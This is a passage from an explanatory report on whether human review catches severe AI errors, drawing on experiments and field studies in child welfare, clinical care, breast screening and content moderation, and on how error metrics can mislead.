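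The researchers tried to capture this 8.9% with rules that used the person's answer when the AI's confidence was low or the person's was high. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four of the 952 test items. This gain may be luck, and the researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a small gain from no gain. It also didn't measure the severity of errors, so it couldn't show whether people occasionally prevented a severe one.

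Shi and colleagues had no more success with similar rules. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, and for each combination they kept the rule that performed best on the test data. Even with this advantage, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

The share of rescuable items can also mislead because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose an AI gets 34.7% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, the same error rate Sonnet had on its questions. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get half of those right, or about 17.4% of all the questions. A perfect chooser between the AI's answers and the coin tosses would therefore reach 82.7%, higher than the 78.0% for Sonnet and real people.

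Real people have some relevant knowledge, and not all of the real questions were yes-or-no, so luck explains only part of the 12.7%. An evaluator could estimate how much by checking whether different people correct the same AI errors. If one person's corrections predict another's, people can probably recognise something in those items. If they don't, no reviewer could tell in advance which of their own answers to trust, so no reviewer could achieve the perfect chooser's score.

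People in both experiments had some distinctive strengths. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Patterns like these are a better guide to what people should review than a single figure for all rescuable items. The participants were members of the public, and experts might find other kinds of errors.

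### Child-welfare screeners with wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test with trained staff and real consequences. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from administrative records. If the model estimates a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the system marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

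For a time, the system wrongly read some of the model's inputs as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool, leaving out those that staff were legally required to investigate.

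Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share of calls whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

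Staff were less consistent about scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the system marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So they declined the mistaken ones more often, even though declining required approval. Some investigations of the mistakenly marked calls may have been justified, since most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. For displayed scores below the highest range, the researchers found no clear sign that staff corrected scores that were too high.

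The tool did influence staff, so they weren't avoiding the fault simply by ignoring the scores. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the calls that deserved a mandatory mark. Afterwards, they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the staff's information and experience. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs weren't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it is uncertain whether staff who started later would do as well.

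Staff may have reached the right decision without noticing that a score was wrong, by weighing it against what the caller said. This makes no difference to the family, but it means that even when staff have a good record of overriding wrong outputs, an organisation can't be sure that anyone will report the underlying fault.

This study comes closer than the laboratory experiments to measuring whether people correct severe errors, because a score that is far too low for a child at high risk could lead to serious harm. But its standard of correctness was the recalculated score, not what happened to the child. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the rest. This suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. The same check is impossible for the calls that staff declined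 to investigate, where the worst mistakes would be.

### Shared information and shared errors

One explanation for the disappointing averages is that people and AI models often rely on the same information. Suppose the AI takes a wrong profit figure from a company's press release, and the colleague checking the brief remembers the figure from the same release. The colleague may treat the match as independent confirmation, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*.

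Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate its effect. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number from their own information and the AI's. The *precision* of a piece of information is one divided by the variance of its error, so more precise information is more useful. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the person treats the two sources as independent, the mean squared error is:

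loss = 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

Here *p* is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* is the precision of the person's information and *a* is the precision of the AI's. The first term is the loss if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which includes both the AI's lack of new information and the person's double counting. The table gives the losses when *p* and *h* are both 1 and the overlap is 60%:

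| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The person does slightly worse with the weakest AI, because it mostly repeats what they already know. When the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Above that, the AI does better without the person. This roughly matches the meta-analysis, in which adding a person to an AI that was better than the person made the results worse.

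If people allowed for the overlap correctly, the AI's information would never make them worse, and they would always add something. The problem in this model is therefore how people combine information, which training or better interfaces might improve. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't improve, a sufficiently capable AI will eventually do better alone. That conclusion is about mean squared error and doesn't establish whether the person or the AI makes the worst errors.

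Even a perfectly rational person can struggle to use an AI well without knowing how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone can use an AI's prediction and be certain of not doing worse on average. If the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. If they do, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to compensate.

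Byun and Wilder found that people's forecasting errors were correlated with an AI's. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Some shared error is unavoidable, because no one foresees certain events. Asking the AI for contrarian reasoning lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the other prompts the researchers tried hardly changed them.

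Someone who knows how the AI's errors relate to their own can benefit from any new information the AI provides. For ordinary errors, they could learn this from a record of past outputs that shows their answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. Building a record that shows this for severe errors would take far longer.

When people and AI make different errors, combining their judgements can work well. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either kind alone. Independent judgements are especially valuable for rare problems. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is only 6.5% after a flag from one of them, compared with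 83% after a flag from both.

The same calculation applies to severe errors in AI outputs. If a reviewer and an independent automatic check had these detection rates, an output that both flagged would almost certainly be worth examining. But acting only on those outputs would catch 49% of the severe errors. An organisation that has the capacity to examine more false alarms should also look at outputs that only one of them flagged.

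### Following the AI and recognising its mistakes

People corrected fewer errors after seeing the AI's answers, and shared information can't fully explain why. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may also contribute. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Participants tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right.

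This help raised people's overall accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. So people benefited mostly by adopting the AI's right answers, which doesn't help an organisation that would have used the AI's answers anyway. Unlike in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, there was no sign that help made people less accurate on questions the AI got wrong.

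People still chose badly when Shi and colleagues shuffled Sonnet's candidate answers and hid which one it ranked highest, so the order can't be the only problem. When the top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about people's preferences. Random choice would have been right at least twice as often. Perhaps the rationale for the wrong answer was persuasive, or perhaps the AI's most likely mistakes also seem natural to people.

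Dividing the work into smaller parts can hide the error altogether. In one method Xu and colleagues tested, the AI split each question into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. This helped with questions about facts and long texts, but not with detecting deception. For example, when the AI broke down a suspicious conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about the gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

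A reviewer also has to recognise which outputs are wrong, and people who are worse than the AI at a task may be poor at this too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this explains the contrasting results of experiments in which an AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

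The AI's own confidence is only a partial substitute for this skill. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Reviewing only low-confidence outputs would miss the errors the AI makes confidently, which may include some of the worst.

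People might learn to recognise an AI's mistakes if someone told them when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and finds that most of the research gave participants little opportunity to learn, for instance by withholding the correct answers. It finds tentative evidence that studies with feedback had better results. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also received feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

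Feedback is hardest to provide for rare severe errors. If 1% of outputs contain one, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs will see one such error on average, and may never find out if they miss it. An organisation that plants known errors could tell reviewers which ones they missed, which would give them far more practice than real errors provide. An experiment could test whether this feedback helps reviewers catch more real errors by assigning it at random and grading errors by severity.

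## What studies of clinical review found

Clinical studies are more useful than laboratory experiments for finding effects on severe errors, because many of them grade harm or count serious errors such as missed cancers. But clinicians use AI in several ways, and only some of them are review. Doctors review AI output when they edit a reply it drafted, for example, but not when they ask a chatbot for advice and then write a treatment plan themselves. A good plan written this way doesn't show that the doctor would have caught a bad plan written by the AI.

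### Draft replies to patients

Several large US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and a clinician can edit or discard each draft. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts for 18 such messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average and that only one physician corrected all four. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

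These figures imply that the physicians edited about 22% to 32% of the erroneous drafts without removing the error. Anyone relying on a log of edits would count those drafts as reviewed. The physicians' opinions did not reveal the problem either, since 90% of them found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

The experiment measured whether physicians addressed each of four errors, but not how much harm each error could do. With so few errors, a tail average would add little. Thirteen of the 20 physicians missed even the error that was caught most often, so most physicians missed the most dangerous error, whichever it was. This rules out the most hopeful explanation, that physicians caught the dangerous error and let only trivial ones through.

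It is harder to tell whether physicians do better with real patients. Errors were common in the experiment, appearing in four of 18 drafts, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. But no patient was waiting for the reply, so the physicians may have taken less care than usual. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in working clinics where clinicians used 12% to 36% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft.

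A clinician who discards a dangerous draft prevents the harm it could have caused, so review in practice may work better than the experiment suggests. The pilots can't confirm this, because they mostly recorded how often clinicians used the drafts, how much they edited them and how long this took. A hospital could find out by grading the discarded drafts as well as the ones clinicians sent.

In one study that Hu and colleagues review, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death. If clinicians caught a third of those, the share caught in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, between four and five replies in every hundred would still carry that risk. This estimate is rough because it combines results for different drafts and different doctors.

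### Dictated notes

Older evidence on dictated notes looks much more encouraging. In *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) credit human review with reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures, from the study of dictated notes by Zhou and colleagues, are correct as shares of notes with at least one such error. But the reduction combines the effects of two checks, first by a professional transcriptionist and then by the doctor.

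In total, 121 fewer notes contained a clinically significant error, and the transcriptionists' stage accounts for 106 of them. This matters because AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, usually pass the draft straight to the clinician. The doctor's own stage is therefore a better guide to what a clinician's review achieves. The counts of individual errors are more informative than the counts of notes:

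| | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 |
| After the doctor | 328 | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced total errors by 94% and significant ones by 91%. The doctors reduced total errors by only 29%, but significant ones by 49%. Judging the doctors by total errors would underrate them, just as judging Reviewer B by mean loss does in the running example. The doctors seem to have concentrated on the errors that mattered, although this rests on a difference of 20 significant errors.

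Some of the doctors apparently signed notes without reading them. Transcriptionists who can't make out a word leave a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. These marks work like seeded errors, because anyone who reads the note will see them. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

Zhou and colleagues also counted an error as significant if it could affect the patient only indirectly, through a billing mistake or a lawsuit, so a wrong dose and a wrong billing detail counted the same. Grading the severity of the 41 errors that reached the doctors and the 21 that remained would show whether the doctors caught the worst ones. They missed at least one dangerous error, in the oxycodone prescription.

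These results may not apply to current AI scribes, which summarise a conversation instead of typing out what the doctor dictated. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented content, and that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Graders considered 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That makes about 6.5 such inventions per thousand note sentences and 5.8 such omissions per thousand transcript sentences, so a reviewer needs to check for both.

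### Nurses with an AI's prediction

Clinicians may also see an AI's prediction while they judge a patient for themselves. In the nurse study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* and described by Morey, Rayo and Woods in AI Frontiers, participants rated their concern about each intensive-care patient from 1 to 10. They worked either without AI help or with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes on which vital signs were relevant, or both. The gains of 53% to 67% came with the most accurate predictions, and the losses of 96% to 120% came with the most misleading ones.

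The percentages express the change in the nurses' concern as a share of the difference between their average ratings for emergencies and for other patients without AI. Suppose nurses without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4. A loss of 120% would then lower the rating for an emergency by 3.6 points to 3.4, so the nurse would be less worried about that patient than about a typical patient in no danger.

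The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy, so before the experiment the two looked like a promising combination. But when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, the nurses got it wrong too. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Adding the notes on vital signs to the prediction made no significant difference.

Even with the smallest gain and the largest loss, average performance would improve as long as fewer than about 31% of the predictions were misleading. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately or badly.

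Even these separate results are averages of concern ratings, so they don't show how many nurses would have left an emergency patient without help. To find out, the researchers could set the rating at which a nurse should call a doctor, then count the emergencies rated below it. But ten patients are too few to estimate how often nurses would miss emergencies on a ward, especially since the researchers chose the cases to test the AI's weaknesses. The study is strong evidence that a bad prediction can mislead nurses, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether nurses with AI do better than the AI alone.

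### Pathologists and missed cancers

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that comes closer to review, and its results are better than its title suggests. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 throat biopsy slides, once with AI help and once without, at least two weeks apart. Each slide showed normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that can become cancer), or invasive carcinoma. The AI gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis.

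The 39 carcinoma slides produced 312 readings with AI help, and the pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of them. In 19 of those 35, the AI had missed it too. The AI's reported sensitivity of 84.6% means that it missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so shared errors could occur only on those six slides. This explains why the shared errors were concentrated in six cases, a finding the paper emphasises.

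The figures are enough to reconstruct the before-and-after table for missed cancers. If all eight pathologists had accepted every AI diagnosis, each would have missed six carcinomas, for 48 misses in total.

| Readings of carcinoma slides | Missed after review | Found after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed the carcinoma | 19 | 29 | 48 |
| AI found the carcinoma | 16 | 248 | 264 |
| Total | 35 | 277 | 312 |

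(The paper mentions 15 readings where the pathologist alone was wrong, but its total of 35 requires 16.)

The pathologists caught 60% of the cancers the AI missed and overturned about 6% of its correct carcinoma diagnoses. They missed 35 cancers with the AI, compared with about 54 without it, and the combination also did better than the AI alone. False alarms did not increase. Pathologists wrongly diagnosed carcinoma in 5.3% of their readings of the other slides with AI help, compared with 5.9% without help and 7.9% for the AI alone.

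Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe all 19 shared errors as induced by the AI, which seems too strong. They report that the pathologist had found the cancer unaided in only five of these readings. In the other 14, the pathologist would probably have missed the cancer anyway. Some of the five may just reflect ordinary variation between two readings of a difficult slide.

The severity of the errors also favours review. When pathologists overturned a correct diagnosis of carcinoma, they always chose high-grade dysplasia, the nearest alternative. Some of the errors they shared with the AI were much worse. Two less experienced pathologists followed the AI in diagnosing low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, while two specialists chose high-grade dysplasia. Sensitivity counts all of these as equal misses. A tail average based on how far each diagnosis was from carcinoma would distinguish them.

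The AI missed a cancer on only six slides, and no choice of measure can make up for so small a sample. The eight pathologists' readings of the same slide are not independent, and the six slides were unusually hard, with damaged tissue, awkward cuts or cancer hidden under a normal surface. The AI gave all six a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists still followed its predictions. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, which a larger study could test.

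### Learning from a wrong recommendation

Showing clinicians what happens to their patients may not be enough to correct their trust in an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented drug. An AI labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after each decision.

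The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". If they had treated both groups equally often, about ten more of the 30 "low" patients would have received the drug, and about five more would have recovered. At the end, the physicians still rated the drug more effective for the "high" patients.

This resembles the selective labels problem, in which a decision hides the outcome that would show whether it was right. The physicians saw fewer "low" patients recover with the drug because they withheld it from them, and this seemed to confirm the label. Physicians who treated more of these patients rated the drug as more effective for them. The task was artificial because the physicians knew only each patient's label, and it measured recovery without grading harm. A doctor with a real patient's records would have more reasons to doubt the AI. But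 the experiment shows that a reviewer who rarely overrides the AI may never see the evidence that it is wrong.

### Asking AI for advice

The best evidence on AI as a consultant comes from a randomised experiment that Wu and colleagues ran with the NOHARM cases. They recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. They could use conventional resources but no AI for two cases, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked, including commercial medical AI tools, for the last two. Software scored the resulting 606 plans, 202 under each condition, with the benchmark's severity weights.

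Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Those who used it scored higher still, but this comparison is less reliable because physicians who choose to use AI may differ in skill or have had different kinds of cases. Even the physicians who used AI scored lower than many AI models alone.

One reason is that the physicians left much of GPT-5.4's appropriate advice out of their plans. They sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything the AI recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the AI's advice, evidently because the physicians and the AI had thought of different things.

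Nobody tested this combined plan as a workflow. Adding recommendations can reduce omissions and can't increase them, but it can introduce harmful or unnecessary actions. The score penalises these actions only if they match an option that the experts graded. Still, more than 80% of the AI models' severe errors were omissions, so combining the two lists would plausibly prevent more severe errors than it caused.

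Physicians reviewing a finished plan written by AI would probably keep more of its good recommendations, and more of its bad ones, than physicians who write the plan themselves. A physician writing the plan has to copy in each recommendation, whereas the recommendations in a finished plan stay unless the reviewer deletes them, so any bad ones the reviewer doesn't notice will remain. The experiment doesn't show how many severe errors physicians would remove from a plan written by AI, which a hospital would need to know before adopting that kind of review.

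The published results compare the physicians by weighted score, not by the share of plans with a severe error. A higher score may come from fewer severe omissions or from many small improvements. The researchers could use the same data to find out which, because the experts had already graded every option. With 202 plans per condition, the researchers would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the severe-error rate from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430 plans per condition, and more because the same physicians and cases appear repeatedly.

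Wu and colleagues also tried AI models as reviewers. A second model often improved the first model's plan if the model making the final revision was strong. Models did better at revising another model's work than their own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. A hospital considering human review could include AI review as a cheaper alternative in the comparison, again using severe-error rates.

### Cancers found between screenings

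Breast screening has produced much larger trials. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading, without AI, or to a system that used AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

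*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis had found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones, since the additional cancers might be slow-growing. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a woman has had a clear screening and before her next one is due. These are often found because they grew quickly, so they include many of the misses that matter most, but researchers have to wait about two years to count them.

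*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers in total. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. But the result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

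Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (screen-detected plus interval) that screening found, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is weaker evidence about severe misses than it seems, because sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per thousand and only the number found at screening had risen to 6.4 per thousand, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. Around two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would soon have caused harm.

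Gommers and colleagues also counted the more serious interval cancers, which is close to a tail measure. With AI support, 38 were larger than two centimetres or otherwise more advanced, compared with 48 without it, and 43 were of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. Both differences favour AI support, but chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first about 30% of the time, and one at least as large as the second more than 10% of the time. A trial would need about 360,000 women in each group, nearly seven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction from 48 to 38.

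Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If the same were true in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI would have been visible, and preventing 11 of those would be a large improvement. The invisible cancers add noise to the comparison, so researchers could learn more if radiologists classified each interval cancer without knowing which group the woman was in.

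MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists, and neither group relied on AI alone. The trial therefore supports replacing the second radiologist with AI for many mammograms, but it can't show how many severe errors the remaining radiologist prevents. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and that any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This was better than ordinary double reading. It also prevented the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, which was the problem for the nurses.

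### Whether the results apply to newer AI

Only the studies of dictated notes and throat biopsies compare severe errors across a whole set of outputs before and after review. Both found fewer severe errors after review, but the AI they tested made such errors often. The speech recognition software dates from 2016, and nearly two-thirds of its drafts contained a clinically significant error. The pathology model missed 15% of the carcinomas.

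Review of a better AI could do more harm than good. In the pathology study, reviewers caught 60% of the carcinomas the AI missed and overturned 6% of those it found. At those rates, reviewing an AI that missed fewer than about 9% of carcinomas would increase the number missed. The rates would probably change, since pathologists might trust a better model more and overturn fewer of its correct diagnoses. But the remaining errors might also be harder to see, and greater trust could make pathologists less likely to correct them.

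Most of the AI models in the other studies are out of date too. The studies of draft replies that Hu and colleagues reviewed mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Wu and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 in April 2026 as the strongest model on their test, but its successor, GPT-5.5, was out by the time they published. The studies' estimates of how often AI makes severe errors probably no longer hold. The findings about people, such as physicians sending erroneous drafts unedited or nurses following a bad prediction, may hold for longer because they depend less on the model.

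A newer model also doesn't necessarily make fewer of the errors that people miss. MASAI used version 1.7 of the screening software Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old one. A hospital that judged the update only by the cancers its radiologists already detect would see a clear improvement, even though the software was no better at flagging the ones they miss.

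## What is known about human review in content moderation

On a large social media platform, the AI's output is a decision about a post, and people review only some of these decisions. The AI checks each post and removes it, leaves it up or puts it in a queue for a human moderator. Users can report posts that the AI left up, and they can often appeal when it removes their own.

Severe errors can occur in both directions. If a platform leaves up a credible threat, someone may get hurt. If it removes a video of a war crime, investigators may lose evidence. Suppose software decides what to do with a million posts:

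| | Broke the rules | Did not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Left up | 3,000 | 987,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 988,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software classifies 99.6% of the posts correctly, but software that removed nothing would classify 98.8% correctly. If 20 of the 3,000 violating posts left up are credible threats, and 5 of the 1,000 harmless posts removed are evidence of crimes, a reviewer who corrected those 25 decisions would eliminate every severe error but raise accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.6025%.

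*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) rejects literal accuracy because violating posts are rare. It argues for *precision*, the share of removed posts that broke the rules (90% here), and *recall*, the share of violating posts that the platform removed (75%). These measures separate wrongful removals from missed violations, but they give a credible threat and an advert for fake sunglasses equal weight.

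### What the published measures leave out

A platform can have high precision and still miss most harmful posts. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently judged posts from Bluesky, which moderates with a mixture of AI and people. They judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had acted on to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. For example, if Bluesky had acted on 1% of all posts and 2.7% of the rest were unsafe, it would have caught only about 24% of the unsafe posts.

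*Prevalence* is the share of all views that go to posts that break the platform's rules. Platforms estimate it from samples, often weighted towards risky posts. It includes harmful posts that nobody reported, and it gives more weight to posts that more people saw. But a death threat that only its target reads adds just one view. Prevalence also leaves out wrongful removals. If the platform in the example removed another 5,000 posts with average numbers of views, prevalence would fall even if 4,000 of those posts were harmless. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) warns that relying on prevalence may encourage Meta to automate more removals without enough protection against mistakes.

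Appeals do provide evidence about wrongful removals, but the share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of removals that were wrong. In the example, suppose that 40% of the authors of wrongly removed posts appeal, compared with 5% of those whose posts broke the rules, and that the platform decides every appeal correctly:

| | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
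| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 850 | 400 |

The platform reverses 47% of the decisions that people appeal, although only 10% of its removals and 0.4% of all its decisions were wrong. If it made appealing harder, so that only 10% of people whose posts were wrongly removed filed an appeal, the reversal rate would fall to 18% even if the original decisions were no more accurate. This is another case of selection by outcome. The table omits the 3,000 violating posts that were left up, because their authors have nothing to appeal.

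Dividing the 400 reversals by all 10,000 removals is more informative. If the appeal decisions are right, at least 4% of removals were wrong. That assumption may be too strong when software decides the appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only to AI.

Changes in appeals over time can give reason to suspect that more posts are being removed by mistake. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's figures on appeals and their success to examine whether a jump in enforcement came from removing more posts that broke no rules. But a change in who appeals could produce the same pattern as a change in the number of mistakes.

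### What European law requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to report the number of complaints, the decisions on them, the median time taken to decide them and the number of reversals. Platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, providers have had to publish these reports at least once a year since February 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added standard templates.

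The Act does not define the error rate. Wei and colleagues point out that it specifies neither which posts to test the software on nor what counts as a correct decision. In the example, a platform could report an error rate of 0.4% if it tested all decisions, or 10% if it tested only removals. If it used its moderators' decisions as the standard, the moderators could never be counted as wrong. An error rate for the software alone also doesn't show whether moderators improve the decisions.

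The reports also often give unconnected figures for moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Readers therefore can't follow a group of posts from the software's decision to the moderator's and then to the appeal. Legal scholar Zornetta (2026) notes a long-standing criticism that transparency reports serve as public relations, and considers the Act's independent audits an important response. Auditors can check whether published figures are right, but measuring the effect of human review still requires comparing decisions before and after it.

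### Reporting illegal posts with AI help

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to study the user reports that bring posts to a platform's attention. They recruited members of the public in Germany, not professional moderators, and analysed results from 450 of them. Each person looked through an imitation feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, such as an offer of opioids without a prescription. To report a post, participants had to choose the legal provision it broke, give reasons and recommend an action.

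The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of 150. One group had no AI help, one saw a single recommended provision with a short reason, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions. In the two groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the arguments also favoured the wrong provision.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
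|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe action after an overbroad suggestion | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The arguments helped a great deal when the AI was wrong. When it was right, the group that saw them did slightly worse, though this difference could easily be due to chance. If we take both differences at face value, the arguments improve average accuracy over the single recommendation only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

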